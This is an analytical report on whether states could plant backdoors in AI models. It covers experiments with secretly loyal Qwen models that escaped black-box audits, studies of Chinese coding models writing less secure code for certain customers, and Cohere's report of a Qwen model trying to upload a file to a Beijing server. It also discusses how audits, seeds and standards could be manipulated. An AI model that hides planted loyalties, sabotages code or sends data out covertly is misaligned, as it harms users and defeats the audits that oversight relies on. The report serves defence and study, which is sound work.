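Lamerton and Roger built their secretly loyal models to test whether black-box audits would expose them. They trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 artificial conversations. In some, the model showed the planted behaviour by encouraging an extremist whose actions would help the chosen politician. In others, the user held no extreme views, or a different politician would have benefited, and the model refused.

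The refusals taught the models when not to act. In new conversations, the loyalty appeared about 70 percent of the time when it was supposed to, but at most 2.5 percent of the time when the user lacked the extreme views and at most 1 percent when another politician stood to gain. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained without the refusals, those two error rates were 22 and 19 percent. A planter can therefore use counter-examples like these to prevent false activations that might give a backdoor away.

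The auditors tried five techniques with prepared prompts. They asked the model directly about its loyalties, had it continue an answer they had begun, had it continue private reasoning they had begun, removed the usual chat format, and had it write the user's side of the conversation. The table gives the results for the three main models.

| What the auditor knew | Audits that exposed the loyalty |
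|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances that activate this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician, but not the circumstances | 0–17%, depending on the model and technique |

Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge, so the zeros in the first three rows represent 1,350 answers. Knowing the circumstances probably did not help because the auditor still had to guess which politician to mention.

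Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, a tool in which an AI model conducts the audit by acting out scenarios with the model under test. Without the politician's name, it could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from the original Qwen models. When they gave Petri both the name and the circumstances, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40 to 50 percent of audits. However, the smallest original model produced loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of audits under the same conditions, so an auditor without a clean copy for comparison could easily have mistaken it for a loyal model.

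Substituting other politicians gave a clearer result. When the auditor had full knowledge, the prepared prompts made the 7-billion-parameter model behave loyally towards the real beneficiary 18 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for four other politicians. This test can show whom a behaviour favours, but only if the auditor already suspects the right person.

Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model rated random samples of the conversations for signs of trouble. It could pick out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, which was still enough to instill the loyalty, but it was less precise than at higher shares. These examples openly encouraged violence, though, so they were much easier to spot than the harmless-looking answers in Phantom Transfer.

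The study did not test white-box methods, which may do better. Lamerton and Roger cite an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues, in which teams audited a model without knowing its hidden objective. Direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions, but tools for analysing the model's internal activity could recover the objective.

### What a positive test is worth

If implants are rare, even a good detector can be wrong about most of the models it flags. Suppose, as an illustration, that 1 percent of models carry an implant, and that a test flags 90 percent of those and 20 percent of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, 100 carry an implant, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 1,980 of the 9,900 clean models. The probability that a flagged model carries an implant is therefore 90 out of 2,070, or about 4 percent.

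A second test with the same error rates would raise the probability of an implant to about 17 percent if both tests flagged the model and their errors were unrelated. The second test would add little if both reacted to the same harmless oddity. Reducing false alarms helps more. If a single test flagged only 1 percent of clean models, a flagged model would have about a 48 percent chance of carrying an implant.

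In the original example, a model that passes has only about a 0.1 percent chance of carrying an implant, assuming the test catches 90 percent of real implants. Researchers can measure this detection rate only on backdoors they know about, mostly ones they built themselves. The true rate could be far lower for implants from a state that has practiced evading the test. Nobody knows what share of released models carry implants either.

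### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot find a backdoor may still be able to neutralise it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is possible for certain prediction tasks, even if the backdoor is undetectable. Two of the four researchers had worked on the 2022 proof that such backdoors can exist. The 2024 method runs the model on randomly chosen inputs and uses the results to calculate the answer for the suspicious input, rather than relying on the model's own answer to it.

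A toy example, again using arithmetic modulo 23, shows the idea. Suppose that the correct output for any input x is 4x. The model's output is correct for every input except 9, where the planter has made it 0 instead of 13, the remainder when 36 is divided by 23. A defender who wants the correct output for 9 picks a random number, say 5, and runs the model on 9 + 5 = 14 and on 5. The outputs are 10 and 20. Subtracting 20 from 10 gives −10, which is 13 modulo 23. This is the correct output for 9 because 4 × 14 − 4 × 5 = 4 × 9.

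Only two of the 23 possible random numbers, 0 and 9, would lead the defender to ask about the poisoned input. The defender can therefore repeat the calculation with several random numbers and take the most common result, which will almost always be right. The defender needs no access to the weights and never learns whether the model had a backdoor.

The method depends on the correct answers following a suitable rule. The rule must describe the real relationship, such as that between applicants' finances and their risk of default, rather than the model, which the attacker may control. One set of proofs covers relationships close to a linear or polynomial function, and lets the defender repair one answer at a time. Another covers relationships made up largely of a few strong wave-like components, known as Fourier components. In that case the defender can remove every backdoor from the model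 at once, but this takes more computation. Ordinary language has no known rule of this kind. The right answer to a question does not follow from the answers to randomly altered questions, so the proofs do not protect a chatbot or a coding assistant.

Defenders of language models have to change the model itself, and knowing where it recognises a trigger may not be enough. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria studied models that switched from English to French or German on a fixed trigger. They separated the models' internal activity into features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while disabling certain others suppressed it. The researchers knew the triggers from the start, which a defender normally would not.

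Further training can work without that knowledge. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a method called targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. It improved backdoor removal in the models tested. Confirming that the backdoor is gone is difficult. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of methods for making models forget, points out that evaluators usually check only the model's answers, while attackers have shown that the supposedly forgotten material can remain in the weights. The survey concludes that nobody can yet certify that a deployed method has removed something rather than concealed it.

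A developer could also abandon the suspect weights and train a new model on the old one's answers. The American company CTGT did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. A DeepSeek model claimed that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, but the new model acknowledged the evidence. CTGT has an interest in the result because it sells models made by distillation, though not from Chinese ones. Hidden behavior may still survive this process, since in Phantom Transfer a preference passed through filtered answers.

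### DeepSeek and politically sensitive words

US officials worry that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors. Semafor reported in July 2026 that nobody had established this with solid evidence. The most relevant findings concern models that write less secure code for some customers than for others.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes tests of DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike ran the full open-weight model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not affect the answers. It gave the model 50 programming tasks, each with 121 versions of the instructions. One version was the plain task, and the others added a phrase about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike ran each version of each task five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model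 scored the code for vulnerabilities. On a sample of 85 answers that a human had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases when the instructions contained no added phrase, and in 27.2 percent when they said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43 percent, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 percent. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

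The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it may appear. Each version of the instructions yielded 250 answers. If the baseline also had 250, a simple calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 3 percent of comparisons. With 120 phrases, three or four such gaps would be unsurprising, and CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for this. The overall pattern is more persuasive, because the topics CrowdStrike highlights are ones that Beijing censors.

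CrowdStrike also found that R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases. Sometimes it drafted a detailed plan in its reasoning and then declined. No outside filter was present, so the refusals must have come from the model's training.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. It suggested emergent misalignment as a possible explanation, in which training for one narrow purpose causes bad behaviour elsewhere. If censorship training taught R1 to associate certain groups with something negative, that association might also have affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike's account includes no reply from DeepSeek.

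### Qwen3-Coder and the American customer

The American consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested four Chinese models and one American model in May 2026. Its report, *What’s in America’s Code?*, found the largest increase in vulnerability score for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, which scored 130 percent higher when asked to build an administration tool for a US federal agency than when the prompt named no customer. The scores of MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rose much less, by 5 or 20 percent. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, showed no change, and the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 18 percent. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five, so Chinese origin alone does not explain the increases.

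The 130 percent figure does not compare American customers with Chinese ones. In other experiments, Booz Allen gave the model longer descriptions of its employer, which differed in more than nationality. The American description mentioned classified systems and US security standards, while the Chinese one mentioned employee records and Chinese standards. Because of refusals, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs. Its appendix is also inconsistent. Booz Allen writes there that the Chinese models refused every request on a topic sensitive to China while accepting the matching request about Russia, but it gives DeepSeek's average refusal rate on the China-related tasks as 8 percent. Booz Allen does not claim to have found a backdoor, and writes that the models "did not generate backdoors".

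In October 2026 Hirundo, an Israeli company that sells a treatment for biased models, published a better-controlled experiment in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026). Hirundo had a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder build a web service that stored users' secrets, and changed only the phrase in the request that named the customer. Hirundo then launched ready-made attacks on the working programs and counted a program as hackable if at least one attack succeeded. This is more reliable than asking another model to judge the code.

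News reports repeated Hirundo's headline figure, that programs for a US defence contractor were 19 percent more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. This is a relative difference. A Russian news report, *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), gives the underlying rates as 70 and 59 percent, a gap of 11 percentage points. Hirundo built 190 programs for each contractor. If the rates include all of them, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 21 points, so the true effect could be very small or quite large.

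Hirundo reported two other gaps. Programs for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to let any user read everyone's secrets. When the prompt included a security instruction, the American contractor's programs were 27 percent more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's, but the contractor's sample was only 70 programs. All three gaps disappeared after Hirundo altered the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

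Luria presents this as the first proof that the weakness is in a model's weights, but CrowdStrike had already run DeepSeek's weights directly. He also describes the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen studies as early evidence of backdoors, a claim neither company made. Hirundo tested one task on one model, and it profits if customers believe that Chinese models need treatment. Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment on Hirundo's earlier finding of political bias in Qwen, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*.

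### Explanations that need no saboteur

These results are best explained as a side effect of censorship training. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so developers have a reason to train models to avoid certain subjects. Hirundo's treatment supports this explanation, because it targeted the model's political alignment and also removed the differences in code quality. A separate backdoor aimed at American contractors might have survived the treatment, although a broad change to the weights could have disrupted that too.

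Skewed training data could have a similar effect without any political training. A model learns from the code and text that surround a name, and those differ between American and Chinese companies. To test this, researchers would need to train the same model on altered data, which is hard without the original dataset. Willison (2025), commenting on an earlier Qwen model, identified the closed training data as the root problem. Even with the weights, outsiders cannot rule out that a model would add backdoors to the code it writes.

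The wording of a prompt can also change the result. A program for a federal agency may need more features than one for an unnamed customer, and so have more places for mistakes. Booz Allen recorded MiniMax's model citing a rule against helping with any military work, then complying and producing unusually poor code. Such a rule could harm American defence customers without singling them out. Hirundo's comparison of two defence contractors largely avoids this problem, while Booz Allen's comparison with an unnamed customer does not.

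The flaws also look unlike a carefully planned implant. A state that wanted access to American defence software would presumably prefer a weakness that only it could exploit, but Hirundo broke into the programs with attacks that anybody can download. And 59 percent of the programs for the Chinese contractor were hackable too, a poor result for a state that wanted to protect its own industry. A crude attempt to weaken American software in general is still possible, but it would have left China's own users exposed as well.

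### An attempted upload to Beijing

A suspicious action, like a statistical difference, can have several explanations. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing during a security test. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use external tools, but it then tried to upload a short test string. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection.

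IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that the model attempted such transfers in fewer than one in 100,000 of its actions. Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million actions a week could see up to 100 attempts a week. Cohere said it could not establish whether the behaviour was deliberate. Alibaba was not immediately available for comment.

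Outside researchers offered an ordinary explanation, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Developers train such models in thousands of practice environments. If many of these saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to do the same elsewhere. Critics objected that Cohere, a potential rival of Alibaba, had typed the beginning of a network command and let the model complete it, which could steer the model towards the behaviour. Cohere replied that the model had made the original attempt without such prompting, and published the records of its tests.

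The server's location can't show whether the behavior was deliberate, because we would expect an Alibaba address under either explanation. The model sent a meaningless test string. It would be stronger evidence of intent if the model had looked for valuable files and sent those, especially if it did so only on certain computers.

### What would establish intent

How much proof of intent someone needs depends on how they plan to use it. A buyer choosing a coding model only needs to know whether the model writes unsafe code. Booz Allen, for example, recommended that the US government block Chinese models by default in government and critical infrastructure, although it had found no deliberate sabotage. Accusing a state of sabotage also requires evidence of what people did and why.

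Training records could supply much of the missing evidence. They might show that somebody added a set of unusual examples, when, and with whose approval. They could also clear a developer by showing that the behaviour came from ordinary data. According to CrowdStrike, Chinese law obliges AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so if China is the suspect, it may be better placed to inspect the records than its accusers. Records are less useful if an outsider poisoned public web pages, since they would show only that the developer had collected those pages along with many others.

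Some triggers would be hard to explain as accidents. Ordinary training could make a model react badly to the word "Tibet", but it would be very unlikely to teach a model to disable a password check when it saw one long, random string. A working signature check in the weights would be even stronger evidence of intent, because somebody must have built it. Such a discovery would show that the backdoor was deliberate, but not who made it. Neither the trigger nor the beneficiary would reliably identify the maker, because a rival could choose a trigger that appeared to incriminate another country, and anybody could train a model to favour a given politician and then let others discover it.

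Identifying who planted a backdoor would probably require testimony or documents. A defector could describe the order and explain how the developer or intruder carried it out. Leaked documents could record the plan, the payment or the use of the backdoor. Defectors may have motives to exaggerate, though, and documents may be forged. Either kind of evidence is much stronger if it includes a detail that investigators can test, such as an undisclosed trigger that then works on the released model.

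In the Dual_EC_DRBG case, the mathematics showed only that whoever generated Q might have a secret key. The evidence of intent came from the 2013 documents, including a budget document that described a general policy of influencing standards.

The NSA budget document described only a general policy, but it was informative about Dual_EC_DRBG because researchers already knew the exact weakness and where to look for its author. A language model has no single constant with a known author. Its behaviour may come from millions of web pages, contractors, employees or another company's model. A leaked document describing a general policy of influencing AI models would therefore prove less, unless it also named the model and explained how the planted behaviour got into it.

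## What an AI counterpart of a corrupted standard would be

Three features made Dual_EC_DRBG a good carrier for a hidden weakness. The standard did not explain where one of its constants, Q, came from. Bernstein and colleagues report in their history of the generator that none of the documents from NIST's 2004 workshop named a designer. Companies adopted the generator because certification rules and default settings favoured it. Few people had reason to examine it. Anyone could buy the ANSI and ISO texts, but their price hindered public evaluation, and cryptographers who disliked the design assumed that engineers would avoid it.

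The table compares six candidates in AI against these features. The entries are judgements about the opportunity for tampering and do not imply that anyone has tampered with the candidates.

| Candidate | What outsiders cannot explain | Why developers adopt it | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-number generators in AI software | Little, if the code is open | Default in popular libraries | Few people |
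| Shared datasets and base models | How the maker chose the data; what the weights do | Cheaper than making their own | Many people, with weak tools |
| Official test suites | Why the authors chose these cases, sample sizes and pass marks | Law or purchasing rules | Few people, if the cases are secret |
| Watermarking and provenance schemes | Who holds the secret keys, and what else the marks reveal | A law or common standard could require it | A few specialists |
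| Model file formats | Almost nothing | Compatibility | Many programmers |
| Management standards | Nothing that enters a model | Certification and legal benefits | Companies and auditors |

### What the standards bodies are writing

Most international AI standards come from SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its European counterpart, JTC 21, belongs to the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. According to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, SC 42 had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was developing 48 more, while JTC 21 had published 18 and was developing 35.

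Judging by their titles, most of these documents tell an organisation what to do and what to record. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, describes a management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews a company uses to control its AI work. Others on ISO's list cover vocabulary, data quality, risk management and human oversight. A state would gain little by corrupting such a text, because no constant or code passes from it into a model. The state could leave out a duty or word it vaguely, but any reader could see the omission or the vague wording.

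The first European standard written to support the EU's AI Act also prescribes process. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management system for companies that provide AI systems, intended mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement. Companies may soon have a strong reason to adopt it, much as they did when Dual_EC_DRBG received federal certification. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews such standards and can list them in the EU's Official Journal if they reflect the law accurately. Authorities presume that a company following a listed standard complies with the requirements that standard covers.

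Europe has also shortened its procedure for AI standards. CEN and CENELEC (2025) describe a decision that lets an AI standard skip its final formal vote if an earlier consultation goes well, with comments from that consultation held until the next version. The organisations call this exceptional and temporary. Deferring the comments probably does little harm in a management standard, but it would matter more in a technical one. NIST, for example, published Dual_EC_DRBG with a bias that two research papers had already reported.

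American institutions have kept a large role. ISO lists ANSI as the secretariat of SC 42. A banking committee working under ANSI's rules was the first to consider Dual_EC_DRBG, but the secretariat is an administrative post and does not let ANSI dictate the text. NIST writes "zero drafts" of AI standards and submits them to standards bodies as proposals. This resembles the American replacement for ISO's random-number draft in 2003, except that NIST now publishes its drafts first and puts the comments on the public record. Its draft on testing will set out a general framework and will not focus on specific methods.

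Some newer projects are more technical. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative promotes open protocols for agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. A protocol specifies exactly what products send one another, so it could carry a weak default setting into many of them. SC 42 is drafting standards on measuring the performance of classifiers, evaluating language systems and using statistics to assess the robustness of neural networks, and has begun one on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. A test method can contain a sample size or pass mark that determines which systems pass. The claim that AI standards prescribe process is therefore mostly right for now, but it will become less so as these projects finish.

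### Random numbers that overstate safety

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson showed in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) how bad random numbers can corrupt a safety measurement. They studied randomised smoothing, a method for estimating how much someone could alter an image before a classifier changed its answer. A program adds random noise to thousands of copies of the image, and the classifier labels each copy. The more often it gives the same label, the larger the certified radius, within which no alteration should change the answer.

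The radius is R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where p is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that get the most common label, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25, a share of 84 percent gives a radius of about 0.25, and a share of 97.7 percent gives about 0.5. The formula assumes the noise follows the bell curve. Distorted noise can miss the alterations that would fool the classifier, which makes the calculated radius too large.

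The researchers altered the default random-number generator of NumPy, a popular software library, and certified 500 small photographs with 10,000 noisy copies of each. Some versions of the attack skewed the noise to one side, and others concentrated it near zero. The table shows the strongest and mildest version of each. The middle column gives the number of images that the normal and altered systems labelled alike but whose radius grew by more than half. The last column shows how many of 1,000 sequences, each a million bits long, passed the simplest of NIST's 15 tests for random-number generators. NIST expects at least 980 sequences from a good generator to pass.

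| Version of the attack | Largest exaggeration of the radius | Images exaggerated by more than half | Sequences that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed, strongest | 81 times | 28% | 0 |
| Skewed, mildest | 18 times | 9% | 299 |
| Concentrated, strongest | 41 times | 26% | 0 |
| Concentrated, mildest | 6 times | 7% | 309 |

An exaggerated radius can be dangerous. In earlier work on another set of images, attackers who searched up to twice the true radius had a 53 percent chance of finding an alteration that fooled the classifier.

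NIST's tests caught every version of the attack in sequences of a million bits, although Dahiya and colleagues write that the tests fail to detect it. The two mildest versions escaped until the sequences grew beyond about 100,000 bits, so an attacker has to weaken the attack to hide it. NIST's recommended minimum for the three most effective tests is only 100 bits, so a laboratory could follow the guidance and miss these two versions. The version that exaggerated the radius by at most 6 times also passed a separate check on whether 5,000 noise values followed the bell curve.

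The experiment altered one library's code, not the standards, so the attacker would need access to that software. The attack also gives no exclusive access, because anybody who wants to fool the classifier benefits from the false assurance. The experiment is relevant to standards because of the test settings. NIST published its suite in 2001 for cryptography, which needs unpredictable numbers, whereas randomised smoothing needs numbers with an accurate distribution. A suite designed for cryptography can therefore pass a generator that is unfit for smoothing, even without sabotage.

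Dahiya and colleagues call for standards that test the distributions machine learning actually uses, with larger samples. Such tests will still make mistakes. None of their checks for a bell curve reliably caught every attack, and the untampered generator failed one of them at 100,000 values. Constant checking is also impractical, since NIST's test suite takes hours to run. Machine learning uses so many random numbers that a new generator as slow as Dual_EC_DRBG would probably find few users there. Developers have instead accepted less security in exchange for speed. The default generator in PyTorch, another popular library, uses a cipher that its designers deliberately weakened to make it faster.

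### Shared models, tests and keys

The closer counterpart of a corrupted standard is a component that developers copy into their products or a test that their products must pass. Developers already reuse shared datasets and base models this way without any committee's approval, and these leave far more room for an unexplained choice than a single constant does. If a dataset became an official reference, developers would also be under pressure to use it to get their products certified. But a state that planted a backdoor this way would have less control over it than NSA had over Q, because further training can weaken the backdoor unpredictably.

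A corrupted test would work by omission. For example, an official security test for coding models that never named the customer in its requests could not reveal the gap that Hirundo measured between Qwen3-Coder's programs for American and Chinese defence contractors. An author who left such cases out on purpose could call it an oversight, and nothing in the test would show otherwise. Authors also have an honest reason to keep test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to answer them. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the test for omissions, just as it prevented them from looking for flaws in the Clipper chip's algorithm. An omission alone would not give a state access, because the model would also need to have a weakness that the test misses.

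Watermarking is the closest mathematical parallel to Dual_EC_DRBG. Some schemes mark AI-generated text or images with a pattern that only the holder of a secret key can recognise. If everybody knows who holds the key, the arrangement resembles Clipper and is not a backdoor. It would become one if the pattern also carried undisclosed information, such as the user's identity, that a state could read with a second key. Companies would adopt such a scheme widely if a law or common standard required it. NIST has listed watermarking and signed records of a file's origin among topics it may revisit if it extends its zero-drafts project beyond the pilot.

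File formats are a poor place to hide anything, because a format's specification has to explain every field so that other people's software can read the file. A format that lets files run code when opened is dangerous, but that feature is visible in the specification.

### Constants with nothing up the sleeve

A standard that needs constants can use nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers, which come from a public procedure. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) examined how much protection these numbers give. They framed the paper as mock advice to a saboteur who knows a secret weakness in some elliptic curves and wants a standard to include one of them. As a harmless stand-in for the weakness, they used the string BADA55 in a curve's constants, written in hexadecimal, which uses the letters A to F as digits.

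A French agency in 2011 and a Chinese one in 2010 issued elliptic curves without explaining how they had chosen them. NIST's older curves come with a seed, a starting value that a public function scrambles to produce the curve's constant. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but the seed is unexplained, so a saboteur could try one seed after another until a weak curve appeared. Bernstein and colleagues took seven hours on 41 graphics processors to find an acceptable curve whose constant began with eight chosen hexadecimal digits, as only about one constant in 4.3 billion does.

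A German consortium called Brainpool answered this objection by taking its seeds from the digits of the mathematical constant e. But a designer still chooses the constant, the starting digit, the scrambling function and the seed length. Each choice sounds natural, and the combinations multiply quickly. Bernstein and colleagues generated about a million such procedures and ran them in a few hours. By chance, BADA55 should appear in the result of about one procedure in 136,000, so they could expect roughly eight successes. They presented one of the successful procedures, which starts from the cosine of 1 and is simpler than Brainpool's.

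A public procedure also protects nobody unless readers run it. The researchers found that none of Brainpool's standard curves below 512 bits came from the procedure in its standard. They found no mention of the discrepancy in Brainpool's documents, although a text published a few years later describes a procedure that does produce the curves.

Even so, a public procedure would have closed the backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. The BADA55 method works when a weakness is common enough to turn up within a million attempts and the saboteur can recognise it. Trying a million procedures for Q would only have given NSA a million points whose d it did not know.

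### Public seeds and repeatable training

AI developers and testers use seeds for many purposes, and some of these uses are easy to manipulate. For example, a testing body might hold 10,000 questions and use a seed to draw 500 of them for a test. If 100 of the questions would expose a certain weakness, about one seed in 170 leaves out all 100. The body could find such a seed almost immediately with a computer and publish it, and everyone who repeated the draw would get the same sample.

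To prevent this, the body can commit to the questions and the procedure first, then take the seed from a later event that it does not control, such as a lottery draw. Several rival organisations could also create the seed together. Each publishes a checksum of a secret number, and once all the checksums are public, they reveal the numbers and combine them. If at least one participant is honest, the others cannot predict the result in advance. But the last one to reveal its number can calculate the result before doing so and withdraw if it dislikes the outcome, so the rules must cover withdrawals.

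Searching for a favourable seed is far more expensive when each attempt requires training a large model. A public seed still stops a developer from substituting random numbers designed to carry a backdoor, provided others can confirm that the developer used it. Another laboratory with the same data and code could in principle check this by repeating the training and comparing the weights, because a generator that starts from the same seed produces the same numbers.

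Dahiya and colleagues note that training is hard to repeat because it relies heavily on chance. Large training runs also split their arithmetic across many processors, and the order in which results arrive can affect rounding errors. Two runs may therefore end with different weights even if nobody tampered with either, and a checker has to decide how much difference to accept. A full repeat takes about as much computation as the original. A checker could repeat only a few randomly chosen stretches between saved copies of the model, but might miss brief tampering elsewhere.

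Successfully repeating the training run would expose replaced weights or doctored random numbers, but not poisoned data, because the second model would learn the same backdoor from the same documents.

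## Whether a state would plant one

By mid-November 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that a state had planted a backdoor in a major AI model. The argument that a state would do so has four premises: the state has access to a model or its training data; an implant gives it something it cannot get more easily by hacking, issuing legal orders, watching users or exploiting flaws it already knows about; the implant survives retraining and reaches its target; and the state can accept the risk and consequences of exposure.

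All four premises must hold for the same implant, but making one more likely to hold makes others less likely. For example, a backdoor that responds to every American program reaches many targets, but testers are more likely to notice it.

The difficulty and risk of planting a backdoor also depend on whose model it is. A state can easily get access to a model that its own companies export, but exposure would damage its own industry. A rival country's model is harder to get access to. If that backdoor is discovered, the rival's company loses customers, while the state that planted it risks retaliation.

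### What governments have alleged

On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order removing DeepSeek's products from civilian agencies. DHS wrote that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that DHS cited research on DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is a separate program from the model. DHS's concern that what officials type into DeepSeek's applications could reach China was better supported.

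A week later Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen model had tried to upload a file to Beijing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that when Cohere gave the model the start of its own command, 23 to 36 percent of the completions contacted an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere took this for an attempt to steal credentials, but the prompting may have steered the model. According to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*, one sceptic who examined Cohere's logs agreed that the model invents suspicious web addresses but found no confirmation of an Alibaba backdoor.

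Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote that Western politicians had never provided solid evidence for their charges against Chinese models. On deliberate backdoors, the public record supports this. The newspaper also reported that versions of Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic, released between April and June 2026 had sent users' sensitive information to remote servers without their consent. A member of the Claude Code team called this an experiment to prevent account abuse and detect distillation.

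If that account is right, the feature may fit the definition of a backdoor, because a company deliberately hid it and gained information from it. But it was in the software around the model, where a developer found it by reverse-engineering the code. *Global Times* did not claim that the US government had ordered the feature.

### What states have done before

The best evidence that a state would plant a backdoor in its own exports is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. In February 2020 the *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported, based on internal intelligence histories, that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. It sold machines to more than 120 countries. Friendly governments received secure models, while others received models whose messages the owners' codebreakers could read. The Germans left in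 the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed in November 2020 that foreign intelligence services had owned the company and that it had exported weakened devices.

The operation depended on Switzerland's reputation for neutrality. It also missed the most important targets, because the Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. A backdoored AI model would have the same limitation, since the governments most worth spying on are the least likely to trust a foreign supplier.

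GEA-1, a 1998 cipher that protected data on early mobile phone networks, is a more ambiguous precedent. It nominally used a 64-bit key. In 2021 Christof Beierle and colleagues showed that two of its three internal registers, which together held 64 bits, could start in only 2^40 combined states. An eavesdropper could therefore search about a trillion possibilities instead of 18 quintillion. Beierle compared the odds of this happening by accident to winning the German lottery twice in a row. ETSI, the European body responsible for the cipher, said it had followed export rules limiting the cipher's strength.

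Users did not know about the weakness, so GEA-1 fits the definition of a backdoor. Unlike Dual_EC_DRBG, it had no secret key, so anyone who obtained the confidential design could exploit the weakness. The evidence points to government pressure through export law, and no public document names an intelligence agency that asked for the flaw.

Banerjee, writing separately from his report with Aarne, cites two other operations as precedents for tampering with a rival's technology. In Operation Merlin, the CIA passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Banerjee adds that the most successful sabotage would never become public, so the small number of known cases proves little about how common it is.

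These cases, like the NSA's Bullrun programme, mostly involve the United States and its allies. That partly reflects which countries' secrets have leaked. For China, the closest case is the altered constant in Juniper's firewalls, and attributing it to China depends on Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed for more than two years to XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems include, became a maintainer, and added a backdoor. It let only the holder of a particular secret key into computers that accept remote logins. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to the backdoor. Many researchers suspect a state because the operation took so much patience, but no government has publicly named a culprit, so the case can't be counted against either country.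 It does prove that somebody was willing to work for years to get exclusive access to a shared component.

### Access through law, staff and stolen credentials

A state can ask its own companies to cooperate and can sometimes compel them. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep its secrets. The article does not mention altering products, and Chinese officials deny that the law obliges companies to install backdoors. Still, a Chinese developer asked to install one would find it hard to refuse, and even harder to make the request public.

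Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, a minister can issue a technical capability notice requiring a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to remove encryption it has applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the recipient may not reveal it without permission. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Britain had used this power to demand access to encrypted Apple backups, and Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers. No public case has tested whether such a notice could require a change to an AI model. Australia has a similar power, but the government may not use it to demand a "systemic weakness".

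American law can also require communications companies to help with surveillance, but in the documented cases US agencies got weakened products into use through standards, secret ownership and, reportedly, payment. The United States therefore passes the same test of access as China and has the longer public record of using such access.

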